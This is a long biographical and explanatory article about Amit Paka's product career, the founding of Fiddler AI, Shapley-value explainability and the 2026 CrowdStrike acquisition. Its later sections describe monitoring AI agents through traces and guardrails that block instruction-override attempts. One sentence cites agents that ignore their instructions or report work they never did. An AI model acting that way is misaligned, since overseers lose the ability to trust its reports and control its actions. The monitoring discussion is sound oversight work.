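# Amit Paka: product career and the co-founding of Fiddler AI

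## Paka's product career before Fiddler

Amit Paka is a product manager and entrepreneur who founded Fiddler AI with the engineer Krishna Gade in 2018. Fiddler, a San Francisco company, sells software that businesses use to explain and monitor their AI systems. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy it. The reported price for Fiddler and a second start-up, Dreadnode, was $495 million in total (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). CrowdStrike was interested in AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools and other software. In its announcement, *CrowdStrike to Acquire Fiddler to Deliver Agent Observability for AI Trust* (2026), the company told customers they would be able to see what every agent did and understand why.

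Fiddler started with a simpler kind of system, the machine-learning model. This is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into an output, such as a score or a prediction, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Explainability methods show how much each input contributed to a given output. Model monitoring means checking a model's inputs, outputs and accuracy once a company is using it.

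Martin's *AI Explains AI*, an article on Nvidia's blog, describes a bank that uses explainability to tell a customer why it declined a loan application, such as maxed-out credit cards or a high ratio of debt to income. Monitoring would instead track the model's performance over thousands of such decisions, for instance whether it still predicts defaults as well as it did when the bank adopted it. Fiddler has sold both. *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup* (Vanian, 2021) mentions explainability in its headline and then describes the company as a maker of tools for monitoring machine-learning systems.

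Earlier in his career, Paka worked on search, online advertising, social apps and payments, mostly for consumers. Little in that work suggested he would start a company like Fiddler. Most accounts of those years are short biographies of the kind that speakers and founders supply themselves. They leave out most dates and contradict one another in a few places.

### Education and first jobs

Paka has a master of science degree from the University of Minnesota and an MBA from the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Humantic AI's *Amit Paka*, a profile published for salespeople who want to approach him. The profile does not give the year of either degree or the subject of the first. Martin calls Paka and Gade classmates at Minnesota, and The Org's *Krishna Gade* lists Gade's degree there as a master's in computer science. Paka may well have studied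 computer science too, but no biography confirms it.

Two job sites also connect Paka to Berkeley. Otta's *Fiddler AI* lists the MBA, and Paka's profile line on Wellfound ends with "Berkeley" and a picture of a bear, the university's mascot. All three sources agree on the university, and the two that name a degree both give an MBA. They don't count as three independent confirmations, though, because they could all go back to what Paka has posted about himself.

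The earliest recorded date in Paka's career is 2004, when he met Natalia Burina at Expedia, the online travel agency. His role there is not on record. Burina, whose background is in software engineering and product management, later built two start-ups with him.

He later worked at Microsoft on the search engine Bing. Burina was also at Microsoft and helped ship the first version of Bing, according to *Natalia Burina*, a page from the investment firm Storm Ventures, where she is a venture partner. No source gives comparable detail about Paka's work on Bing or the dates of his time at Microsoft.

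Some of his advertising work may belong to the Microsoft years. The fullest description of it is in the speaker biography for MLOps Community's *Model Performance Monitoring and Why You Need it Yesterday* (2021), a talk Paka gave to a group for people who run machine-learning systems. It credits him with successful start-up products in four areas:

- paid search, where advertisers pay for a place among search results;
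- contextual advertising, which matches an advertisement to the content of the page around it;
- ad exchanges, the marketplaces where publishers sell advertising space and advertisers bid for it;
- display advertising, meaning banners and other graphic advertisements on web pages.

A search engine like Bing earns money from the first of these, so the connection is plausible. But the biography doesn't link any of the four to an employer or a year, and it gives no product name or figure to support the word "successful".

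### Flockish

Paka and Burina's first company together was Flockish, which made an app for group conversations. ONE's *Flockish*, an entry in a Spanish government database of start-ups, lists a 2011 launch, a Berkeley headquarters and two to ten employees. It describes the product as a location-based mobile service for discovering and interacting with people nearby. Both descriptions could fit the same app if the groups were made up of people in the same place, or the app may have changed between the two descriptions. The Berkeley address suggests that Paka started Flockish during or soon after his MBA, but this is a guess without a date for the degree.

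The founders sold Flockish in 2012, but accounts differ on the buyer. Paka's Wellfound profile names eBay, as does a 2015 article that lists Burina as co-founder of Paka's next company. AI Accelerator Institute's *Amit Paka*, a speaker biography for an April 2026 event, instead describes him as having founded companies "bought by Samsung and PayPal".

The most likely explanation is that eBay owned PayPal at the time. PayPal (2013) still described itself as an eBay company in a September 2013 press release. The two had separated by July 2015, when Anyanwu (2015), in *EBay announces acquisition of consignment startup, Twice*, called the purchase of Twice eBay's first since the split. Paka went to work at PayPal after the 2012 sale, so he could loosely have described either company as the buyer. The Org's *Natalia Burina* lists eBay among Burina's former employers. eBay is the better answer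 because the older article and Paka's own profile both name it. No source identifies which part of eBay took over Flockish or what became of the app.

### In-store payments at PayPal

Paka was head of product for in-store mobile payments at PayPal, according to Humantic AI. Otta gives his title as "Head of Product at Paypal", which suggests he ran the company's whole product range. The longer title is more believable, because MLOps Community also limits his job to consumer in-store mobile payments, where it credits him with launching "hardware beacon payments" among other things.

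That product was PayPal Beacon, which the company announced on September 9, 2013. It was meant to let customers pay in a shop without taking out a card, a wallet or even a phone. In a blog post, PayPal's president, David Marcus, described the methods the company had tried first (Marcus, 2013). Location tracking by GPS and Wi-Fi needed a phone signal and a good data connection, was too imprecise indoors, and ran down the battery if left on all the time. Geofencing, in which a phone reacts when it crosses a virtual boundary on a map, worked for only a limited number of places.

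PayPal chose Bluetooth Low Energy, a low-power, short-range radio technology. The shop plugged a small device into a power outlet. Engadget's *PayPal unveils Beacon* (2013) described it as a USB stick that detected when a customer with the PayPal app walked in. The phone did not need a signal or GPS, and the customer did not have to open the app. If the customer had chosen hands-free payment for that shop, the phone vibrated or made a sound to confirm the check-in, which Marcus said took milliseconds. The customer's photograph then appeared on the till screen so that the cashier could greet them by name and match their face to the account, and the customer only had to say yes to pay.

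For each shop, customers could choose whether to check in, and whether to have the app ask before each payment or go fully hands-free. PayPal said it would not track people constantly, and that neither it nor the merchant would receive any information if someone declined to check in or ignored the prompt. Engadget said the device would not follow customers' movements inside the shop, but that letting a shop charge people so easily would naturally raise some concerns.

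Beacon worked only with point-of-sale systems compatible with PayPal. The company listed eleven at launch, including Micros, NCR and Revel. PayPal also invited 100 outside developers to build on the system, and suggested uses such as self-checkout on a customer's own phone and sending a café a customer's usual order as soon as they walked in. Trials were to start in the last quarter of 2013, with a full release in early 2014.

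It is hard to judge how much of this was Paka's doing. He is not named in the press release or in Marcus's post, which refers to "the team". Launch announcements rarely name anyone below the president, so the omission is only weak evidence that he did not lead the work. But the claim that he did lead it rests on biographies written years later, which do not include the number of shops or customers that used Beacon.

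### Parable: who founded it and who bought it

Paka and Burina's second company made Parable, an app for posting pictures. Both founders' biographies describe it in nearly the same words, as a "creative photo network". Humantic AI lists Orange Peel Labs, Inc. instead of Parable, with Paka as founder and chief executive and Samsung as the buyer. Orange Peel Labs was probably the legal name of the business behind the app, rather than another company that Samsung bought, because Paka's Wellfound profile lists only Flockish and Parable as companies he founded and sold.

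MLOps Community says that Paka "founded Parable" and doesn't mention a partner, while the 2015 article names Burina as co-founder. Both can be true, but the first account suggests that Paka founded the company alone. Burina's biography at Product School, which trains product managers, similarly calls her "the Founder and CEO of Parable" without mentioning Paka.

Sources disagree about who was Parable's chief executive. Product School names Burina, while Otta and Humantic AI name Paka, though Humantic AI lists the company as Orange Peel Labs. The two may have shared the post or held it at different times, or one of the biographies may be wrong. The 2015 article, which is the source closest in time to the events, supports the account that they founded Parable together but doesn't establish who ran it.

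Product School is also the only source that dates the sale to Samsung, which it puts in 2015. The Org lists both eBay and Samsung among Burina's former employers, and Paka worked at Samsung too. One would expect this if each buyer hired the founders along with the product, but the evidence is circumstantial because people join large companies for many reasons. Burina is also not an independent source, since she was one of the sellers, and by June 2023 she was an adviser to Fiddler, according to Products That Count's *Fiddler AI Meta AI Product Leader and Advisor* (2023).

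Both sales likely took place, since the biographies of both founders consistently report them. But no announcement by either buyer has come to light, nor has any press report from the time of either deal. The 2015 article supports the sale of Flockish to eBay, but it was published three years later and may have relied on the founders' account. No price is public for Flockish or Parable, so it is unclear how successful either sale was. Samsung could have paid a large sum for a thriving app or a small one for a team it wanted to hire.

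### Shopping apps at Samsung

Paka first worked at Samsung Mobile, Samsung's phone business, as a director and "entrepreneur in residence", a term companies use for someone with start-up experience whom they employ to develop new products or businesses. Humantic AI's profile of Paka gives no dates for this job. If Samsung bought Parable in 2015, the job would fill the time between the sale and January 2017, when he became senior director of product management. He held that position until October 2018, the month he started at Fiddler, according to the same profile. These are the only months given for any of his jobs before Fiddler.

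At Samsung, Paka led the product team for shopping apps, according to MLOps Community. Martin reports that these apps used AI models to recommend things to buy. In Paka's earlier products, as the biographies describe them, the software carried out choices made by the customer or the advertiser, whereas at Samsung a model made part of the choice. Martin traces Paka's motive for starting Fiddler to how little anyone understood the way such models worked.

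## How Paka says he came to explainability

Paka gave his fullest account of what led him to start Fiddler on the MLOps Community podcast in June 2021. He said that at Samsung he kept running into models that made important decisions without explanation. Gade had a similar problem at Facebook, and the company grew out of the two experiences.

Paka was recalling these events nearly three years after he left Samsung, on an episode that his own company sponsored. The available transcript omits the start of his answer and begins with "And so we were using". The missing part probably covered his earlier jobs, because the episode's timestamps, which CEOInterviews' *Amit Paka on EU regulation* reproduces, mark a segment on his "background in tech" at about that point.

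Martin and InApps' *Fiddler Drills into the Decisions Behind AI Decision-Making* (2022) give shorter versions that agree with the outline of the podcast story. Neither mentions the advertising campaign at its centre, so the campaign's details and figures come from Paka alone.

### Samsung's models and the chatbot campaign

Paka watched Samsung's data team struggle to run the models that recommended products in its shopping app. Even keeping track of model versions was hard. Programmers do this for ordinary code with Git, a tool that records every change and can restore any earlier state. A model's behaviour also depends on the data it learned from, so saving the code is not enough to recreate the model.

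Comparing two models was harder still. The team would run the old model for a week, switch it off, and run the new one the week after.

The campaign was Paka's own project. He wanted to find out whether Samsung's customers would buy a product through a scripted conversation with a chatbot in Facebook Messenger. Samsung spent a million dollars on advertisements to test the idea, and a model picked 300,000 people to target from the 21 million in the company's database.

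Paka wanted to know why the model had picked those people, but he could not find out. He wondered whether the campaign had targeted the wrong audience or whether something else was wrong. It sounds as if the results were disappointing, but he did not say how many people bought anything. He also did not say what kind of model it was, what data it used, or whether it was the same one that recommended products in the app.

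Only the campaign raised a question of explainability. A team can track versions and compare models properly without knowing why a model produces a given output.

### Why the weekly comparison failed

Paka called the weekly switch an A/B test, but a real A/B test shows the two versions at the same time to different, randomly chosen groups of users. The difference matters because sales change from week to week for reasons unrelated to the model.

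In an invented example, 2.0% of the app's visitors buy something in the first week, under the old model, and 2.6% in the second, under the new one. The purchase rate rose by 30%, but the weekly figures can't show whether the new model caused the rise. If the second week included a holiday that raised the purchase rate by 30% under either model, the old model would also have reached 2.6% (2.0 × 1.3), and the new one added nothing. If the holiday raised the rate by 40%, the old model would have reached 2.8%, and the team has replaced it with a worse one.

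Running both models during the holiday week solves this, since the holiday affects both groups. Random assignment also keeps the groups alike in other ways, such as how often people shop. If each group has 10,000 visitors and both models have a 2.6% chance of selling to each visitor, luck alone will make the results differ by more than 0.44 percentage points about one time in twenty. A team that wants to detect a smaller improvement needs larger groups.

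A company needs software to split the visitors, send each group to the right model and record who saw what. Gade had already worked on such systems. He told the podcast Datacast that his team at Pinterest built an A/B testing framework from scratch, and that Pinterest tested every change to its interface or algorithms on a subset of users. The team also tracked results in real time so it could withdraw a badly configured experiment before many people saw it.

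### How feature attribution divides a score

Paka did not name a method that would have answered his question about the 300,000 users. The usual candidate is feature attribution, which divides a model's score among its inputs. Fiddler later used one form of it, Shapley values, and Gade told Datacast that these had inspired the company's own explanation algorithms.

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its players according to what each contributes. When Shapley values are used to explain a model's score, the inputs are the players and the score is what they earn together.

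In an invented example, a model scores how likely a customer is to buy through a chatbot. It uses two inputs, how often she opens the shopping app and how recently she bought a phone. Her score is 10 with neither input, 30 with only app use, 20 with only the phone purchase, and 60 with both. Together the inputs add 50 points, more than the 20 and 10 they add separately, so the credit for each depends on which is added first. The Shapley method calculates each input's credit for every order and takes the average.

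| Order | Rise from A | Rise from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 30 (from 30 to 60) |
| B first, then A | 40 (from 20 to 60) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A receives 30 and B receives 20. Together they account for the full rise of 50, from 10 to 60.

A score "without" an input is hard to define because most models need a value for every input. SHAP, a widely used tool for calculating Shapley values, substitutes values from other people's records and averages the resulting scores, so its answer depends on whose records it uses. It might give one set of reasons for picking this customer when comparing them with all 21 million Samsung users, and another when comparing them with people who narrowly missed the cut.

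It also depends on whether the tool draws the missing value from anyone, or only from people who resemble the customer in the inputs it already has. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which app use and phone purchases probably aren't. The survey calls a Shapley value "underdetermined" unless the person reporting it states which approach they used.

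### How far such explanations can be trusted

An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so most tools work from a sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested how much the sampling matters by running SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, with a different set of 100 comparison records each time.

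In one of their examples, a model refuses a loan. The first run gives the main reasons as the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run gives savings, the checking account and credit history. The model and its decision are the same in both, but the lists share no reasons.

How often this happens depends on the data. On a set of 45,000 credit records, with one type of neural network, the top reason differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top reason stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues think the order changes most when several inputs have nearly equal weight, because a small error can then reorder them. They recommend running the tool several times and reporting how much the answers vary.

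This would have been a smaller problem for Paka than for someone who has just been denied a loan, because he wanted to know about a large group, and averaging over thousands of people removes much of the random error. Computing time might have troubled him more. One test by Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases. At that speed, 300,000 cases would take about 33 days, although a random sample of a few thousand would have been enough to see the main pattern. Sarpong and Commey note that a faster method gives exact values without sampling for models built from decision trees.

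Exact Shapley values can also mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first alone determines the output, so changing the second would make no difference. But the first gets a Shapley value of 0 and the second gets 0.25.

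The zero is the average of two changes that cancel out. The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Learning first that the first input is 1 raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. Someone who already knows that the second input is 1 expects 1.25, and learning that the first is also 1 lowers this by 0.25, to 1.

Létoffé and colleagues treat this as a flaw in SHAP and propose scores based on whether an input guarantees the output. The zero may be correct as a measure of how the expected output moves on average, but most people who see a zero beside an input will conclude that the input didn't matter, which is wrong here. The example is artificial, so it proves that the problem can occur but doesn't show how often it does in real models.

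### What an explanation would have told Paka

Even with these limits, feature attribution could have answered Paka's question. It might have shown that the model selected people mainly because they opened the shopping app often, or because they had clicked on earlier advertisements. He could then have judged whether those people were a sensible audience for a chatbot.

It might also have exposed a plain mistake, which a company has good reason to check for before spending a million dollars on a model's choices. In AIM Research's *Unlocking AI for All*, Gade described a model that seemed very accurate at finding cancer in X-rays until an explanation showed that it was relying on marks radiologists had made on the images.

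But Paka could not have learned from an explanation whether the model's choice raised sales. An explanation shows how the model arrived at a score, and people may buy or not buy for other reasons. Sarpong and Commey call it a "pervasive failure" to read an attribution as a causal effect, and say attribution methods "do not compute causal effects on the world".

To measure the effect on sales, Samsung would have needed randomly chosen comparison groups. It could have withheld the advertisement from some of the 300,000, and shown it to some of the other 20.7 million users. The results might have looked like this, again with invented figures:

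| Group | Buyers among those who saw the advertisement | Buyers among those who did not | Effect of the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's choices | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.2 points |
| Random sample of everyone else | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

In this example, the model has found the people most likely to buy, and an explanation of its choices would look sensible. But 28 of every 30 buyers among them would have bought without the advertisement. For every 10,000 people who saw it, the advertisement produced 20 extra sales among the people the model chose and 50 among everyone else, so Samsung would have gained more sales by showing it to a random audience.

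A data team that could not run two models side by side might also have struggled to run this test. Judging by Paka's account, the lack of proper experiments may have hindered understanding of the campaign as much as the lack of explanations did.

### Gade and Facebook's News Feed

Paka and Gade had studied together and overlapped at Microsoft. In Paka's telling, Gade joined Facebook after the 2016 US election, when many people suspected bias in the News Feed, the stream of posts that Facebook ranks for each user. The suspicion was hard to confirm or dispute because a complex combination of models ranked the posts.

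Gade told Datacast that Facebook's News Feed used logistic regression in 2012, a simple method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Within four years, Facebook had moved to combinations of large models, including neural networks. Gade spent nearly two years there as an engineering manager, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs CEO Krishna Gade revamps AI models for trust and transparency* (2021). He recalled people asking why they were seeing a story, why it was going viral, and whether it was real or fake news. Feature attribution can help answer the first question, but it can't establish whether a story is true.

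His team first built a debugging tool for the engineers who worked on the ranking. Before that, the engineers spent hours on each complaint from a colleague about the feed, trying to work out whether the data, the model or one of its inputs was at fault. The debugger, which began as an intern's project, could show that an outdated model was still running, that someone had set up an experiment badly, or that bad data was coming in. It also showed which inputs had raised or lowered a story's score. Much of this was ordinary troubleshooting, and the problem of outdated models was similar to the Samsung team's trouble with versions.

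Another tool, "Why am I seeing this?", gave every Facebook employee a readable explanation of the posts in their own feed. Anyone who disagreed with a suggestion could report it to the team responsible for the feed's quality.

Facebook released a public version in March 2019, after Gade had left to start Fiddler. The announcement, *Why Am I Seeing This?* (Sethuraman, 2019), describes something much less precise than a Shapley value. Users could see whether a post came from a friend or a group they had joined, and which kinds of information generally had the most influence, such as how often they interacted with the person who posted or with that type of post, and how popular the post was.

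Accounts differ on how much of this was Gade's work. Martin credits him with leading the team that built the feature, while Gade told AIM Research only that he "contributed to" such tools. Gade's account fits better with InApps, which describes a cross-company effort. Gade also called the feature the industry's first large-scale explainability tool. That is doubtful, since Facebook had introduced "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014, and Sethuraman says that tool already showed users how their interests, website visits and basic demographics affected the ads they saw.

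Paka was a product manager who depended on a model's choices but had no tools to look into it, while his co-founder Gade had a team of engineers who could build such tools. Gade told Datacast that companies like Facebook and Google could develop their own but that most others lacked the people or the money, and that this led him to start Fiddler.

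## Co-founding Fiddler AI and the roles Paka has held there

Paka and Gade had known each other since graduate school at the University of Minnesota and later worked at Microsoft at the same time. Wellfound lists Gade's next employers as Twitter, Pinterest and Facebook. Paka joined PayPal after selling Flockish in 2012, so they had probably not shared an employer for at least six years when they started Fiddler. Paka had founded companies before, whereas Gade's profile lists only jobs at large technology firms, mostly managing engineers.

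They started the company, at first called Fiddler Labs, in 2018, probably in October. Paka moved from Samsung to Fiddler that month, according to his Humantic AI profile, and Gade left Facebook the same month to co-found the company in Palo Alto, according to *Krishna Gade*, a short YesPress profile. YesPress is a weak source because its profile suggests that Gade spent a year thinking about what "Why am I seeing this?" meant after Facebook had released it to billions of people, but he had left five months before that release. The month is easier to believe because it matches Paka's profile, and Gade also gave 2018 as the founding year in the article that InApps carries.

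### The third founder

Fiddler had a third co-founder, Manoj Cheenath. InApps calls him the company's chief architect, and YesPress also names him as a founder, but Wellfound and Otta list only Gade and Paka. Other accounts mention only one founder. Vanian calls Gade "the startup's founder", and the AI Accelerator Institute calls Paka "the founder of Fiddler".

The InApps article is the better evidence for Cheenath, although InApps did not write it. It ends with a note that InApps belongs to Insight Partners, an investor in Fiddler. This is probably a disclosure from The New Stack, a technology news site that Insight owns, with the site's name changed to InApps. The "2022" in the headline would then be the year the article was copied. The original probably dates from between spring 2020 and June 2021, because it discusses the COVID shutdowns and gives Fiddler's total funding as $14 million,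 a figure that a much larger investment made out of date in June 2021.

### Paka's titles

Speaker biographies from 2020 and 2021 describe Paka as Fiddler's chief product officer, and later sources describe him as its chief operating officer.

| Date | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Chief product officer | Speaker biographies |
| By May 2024 | Chief operating officer | Otta |
| By August 2025 | Founder and chief operating officer | The Org |
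| April 2026 | Chief operating officer and founder | AI Accelerator Institute |
| Undated | Founder, chief operating officer, chief product officer and board member | Humantic AI |

A chief product officer decides what a company should build, for which customers and in what order. Paka had done similar work at PayPal and Samsung. A chief operating officer usually runs the company from day to day, but the job varies a great deal between start-ups and can cover finance and hiring, or sales and customer support. None of the profiles describes what Paka's job as chief operating officer covers.

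Paka changed roles at Fiddler between 2021 and May 2024, possibly because the company was growing. InApps lists 20 employees, while Wellfound lists 51 to 200. Humantic AI gives Paka two titles, which could mean that he took on operations and kept control of the product, or could just be every post he has held.

Whether Paka sits on Fiddler's board is uncertain. Fiddler's company page, *Our Mission is to Build Trust into AI*, names Raviraj Jain of the investment firm Lightspeed as a board member, but it does so under a heading about investors, so a founder could sit on the board without appearing there. Start-up founders often have a board seat, and Humantic AI may well be right that Paka has one.

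### Early customers and investors

When the article that InApps copied came out, Fiddler had seven customers using its software on live models, including a couple of large banks. Some used it to test models before launch, and some to monitor models already in use. Banks were natural early buyers because, as Gade pointed out, financial companies can face lawsuits and heavy fines if their models break the rules. By 2024, Otta described Fiddler's customers as several of the largest US banks and online brands such as Etsy.

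Fiddler received its first large investment, $10.2 million, in September 2019, according to Otta. The second, $32 million in June 2021, was more than twice everything the company had raised before. Vanian reports that Insight Partners led it, and also lists Lightspeed, Lux Capital, Haystack Ventures and Bloomberg Beta among the investors.

Vanian's list includes Lockheed Martin and Amazon, two large companies with their own uses for the technology. Lockheed Martin had already agreed to work with Fiddler to develop and test its software for defence and aerospace. Amazon invested through its Alexa Fund, which was interested in explaining voice and conversational systems. Otta lists a further investment in April 2023 from Alteryx, which makes data-analysis software, but does not give the amount.

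Fiddler may have raised a further $30 million on January 27, 2026. The figure comes from a template page, partly a mock-up, on the company-data service Kscope. The same page lists more than 10,000 customers for Fiddler, which is hard to believe of a company that sells to banks and other large businesses. The investment may come from a real record, since it has an exact date and amount, but Fiddler or an investor would need to confirm it.

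### From explaining models to monitoring them

Fiddler divides its history into three stages. It began with explainability, added observability to follow how models change over time, and now calls itself a "control plane" for AI agents.

Fiddler's commercial problem in the first stage was that companies could get explanation methods for free. InApps lists IBM's AI Explainability 360, Microsoft's InterpretML and Google's What-If Tool among Fiddler's competitors, and all three are open-source. Fiddler's own explanations also relied on published methods. Gade argued that Fiddler's software was worth paying for because it could explain many kinds of model and continuously process a company's predictions, even millions a day.

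Continuous processing allowed Fiddler to look for drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or outputs. Gade said the pandemic had made drift more likely because loan applicants were no longer the same people and businesses as a year earlier. Fiddler's software detected shifts in a model's logged predictions and identified the inputs behind them. Its demonstration used a loan model with inputs such as the interest rate, loan size and the applicant's debt-to-income ratio.

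Feature attribution is useful here because the contributions of the inputs add up to the score. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 5% of applicants in January will default, and 8% in June. The bank calculates Shapley values for both months against the same comparison records, for which the average prediction is 5%. With invented figures, the average contributions might be:

| Input | January | June | Change |
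|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.2 points | 2.1 points | +1.9 |
| Loan amount | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.7 |
| Interest rate | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Age of account | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | 0.0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |

Nearly two-thirds of the rise comes from the debt-to-income ratio, so the bank knows where to look first. Applicants may really have more debt, or a supplier may have started sending yearly debt payments in a field meant for monthly ones. If the supplier's data is wrong, the bank should fix it and leave the model unchanged. The bank can't tell from the table which explanation is right, or whether the 8% forecast is accurate, since that depends on how many borrowers later default.

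Paka was in charge of the product for at least part of this period. He probably had a large say in the move towards monitoring, but Fiddler's account of it uses only "we", without naming him.

### The control plane for agents

Agents need a different kind of record than loan models, which turn one set of inputs into one score. A single request to a company's agent can involve hundreds of operations, according to the chipmaker AMD, which announced a collaboration with Fiddler on November 16, 2026. The agent may look up documents, call several models and make changes in other software before it replies.

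EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) describes how Fiddler organises these records. The smallest unit, a span, covers one operation, such as fetching a document. A trace links the spans that belong to one request, and a session groups related requests.

For example, a customer might ask an agent whether she can return a coat after 40 days. The agent finds last year's policy, which allowed 60 days, and says yes, although the current limit is 30. The servers are running normally and the reply is clear and polite, so ordinary checks find nothing wrong. Someone who opens the trace can see that the agent fetched the wrong document.

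This is a looser kind of explanation than a Shapley value. The trace shows where the process went wrong, which is enough for many repairs, but it doesn't measure how much each part of the agent's input contributed to its choice of document.

Fiddler also sells guardrails, which screen the text going into and out of an agent and block toxic content, private information and attempts to override the agent's instructions. Deutscher reports that Fiddler's own models, called Centor, do the blocking and that the company says they add less than 80 milliseconds to each request they review. A user wouldn't notice a single delay that short, but delays can add up over a long task. If an agent made 200 model calls in sequence and Centor took the full 80 milliseconds to review each one, the user would wait an extra 16 seconds. A company could avoid much of this by reviewing only the riskier steps.

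Before launch, developers can use the platform to compare models and settings and pick the least risky combination. On its page, Fiddler describes the whole product as monitoring, enforceable policies and records for audits.

The name "control plane" is recent. The Org still described Fiddler as an observability company in August 2025. Paka was due to speak on "The control plane for autonomous AI" at an AI Accelerator Institute event in April 2026, but his biography for the event called Fiddler an "AI Observability startup".

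### CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Fiddler

CrowdStrike announced on November 3, 2026 that it had agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, which tests AI systems with simulated attacks. It did not disclose the prices. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode.

If the January 2026 investment took place, Fiddler had raised at least $76 million, and CrowdStrike is paying about five times that. Returns will vary among investors because those who buy in later usually pay more per share. Paka's payout depends on his remaining stake in the company, which is not public.

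CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's software as Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon security platform. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent" and said companies would need one when a regulator or their own board asked what an agent had done. Otto describes the gap CrowdStrike wants to fill. Security software that looks for intruders would miss an agent that has a valid login and uses only approved tools, yet ignores its instructions or reports work it never did.

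*CrowdStrike to Acquire Fiddler to Deliver Agent Observability for AI Trust* promises that customers will be able to "prove it stayed within its task". To do that, a customer would need both a complete record of the agent's actions and a precise definition of the task, but many tasks people give agents are vague. For example, an instruction to "sort out this customer's complaint" leaves unclear whether the agent may offer a refund.

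The purchase had not closed by November 17, when EconoTimes still called it proposed. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects to complete it in the last quarter of its financial year, which ends on January 31, 2027.

Deutscher, Otto and Alspach report no announcement from either company about a role for Paka after the sale. Of the founders, Deutscher quotes only Gade. Alspach reports that Dreadnode's team will join CrowdStrike's Cyber Superintelligence Lab but does not say where Fiddler's people will go. Otto reports that CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash and partly in shares, with the shares handed over in stages as certain conditions are met. Buyers often make staying at the company one of those conditions, which would give Paka a reason to remain for a few years if some of the shares are his.

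## What Paka says companies should check in their AI systems

Paka advises companies to test a machine-learning model before they use it, keep testing it afterwards, and use what they learn to train a better version. Fiddler calls this model performance management (MPM). Gade introduced the name on the company's blog in March 2021, and Paka explained the process stage by stage on the MLOps Community podcast that June.

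By his account, most teams did little of this, though he gave no figures. They trained a model for the highest accuracy, put it into use and left it alone, assuming live data would look like the training data. He said other companies had arrived at answers mostly similar to MPM, such as the "evaluation store", a central record of how a model performs.

### One loan model, from training data to retraining

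Many of Paka's examples came from lending. Before training a loan model, a bank would check its past loans for missing values and for groups with too few examples. If it had lent to few women, for instance, it might need more examples of loans to women.

After training, the bank would use feature attribution to find which inputs matter most, and would also check where the model does worst. Paka said that teams often know a model's overall accuracy but not how that accuracy is distributed. In an invented example, a bank tests its model on 10,000 loans, 1,000 of them in California. The model is correct on 95% of the loans elsewhere but only 65% of those in California, so its overall accuracy is 92%, which looks fine.

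The bank would then compare its current model, the "champion", with one or more "challengers" on recorded applications. This shows where the models disagree, but not always which is right, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

Once a model is in use, the bank would keep monitoring the groups it checked earlier. Suppose it expands in California, which now accounts for 30% of its loans. Overall accuracy falls to 86%, although the model is no less accurate in any state than before. The bank could detect the problem from the overall figure, but it would need to track each state to locate it. It could then add recent California loans to the training data, train a new version and repeat the checks.

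### The comparison with a speed controller

Paka described MPM as an extension of control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system in a desired state. If the target speed is 25 miles per hour and the sensor reads 27, the controller slows the vehicle. For a loan model, the target might be an acceptable level of bias instead of the highest possible accuracy. When live results cross that limit, the team feeds the new data back into training.

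A speed sensor gives its reading at once, but a bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. Paka acknowledged that the true outcome is sometimes missing altogether. A bank can immediately compare the shares of men and women it approves, but to find out whether it wrongly rejects more women, it would need to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists late, costly and missing outcomes among the main obstacles to monitoring. The researchers worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three workshops on the subject in 2025. They also reviewed 87 papers.

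The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already suggested a partial remedy in 2011. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommended "early warning" measures for models whose forecasts take a long time to test. A lender could count missed first payments, for example. The regulators still wanted a full comparison with outcomes later, since a borrower who makes the first payment may default in the second year.

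The comparison is also weak because slowing down always brings the speed closer to 25, but retraining helps only if the new data is better than the old. If a software error started recording every applicant's income as zero, a model retrained on those records would learn to ignore income. In the podcast transcript, Paka recommends feeding live data back into training even when there are "data integrity issues", which would be bad advice in this case.

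Retraining may not remove bias either. If a bank has long refused good applicants from one district, it has no repayment records for them, and more of its own data won't fill the gap. It would have to get data from elsewhere or lend to some of those applicants and see whether they repay. The 2011 guidance gives banks other options when a model has weaknesses, such as limiting its use, adjusting its output cautiously or relying partly on another model.

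### Paka's reasons for companies to do this

Paka said the companies with an urgent need and a budget were those that wanted to use AI but had to satisfy a regulator. Others were worried about their reputation. He mentioned facial recognition software that worked poorly on people with darker skin, and companies that had left that market after protests.

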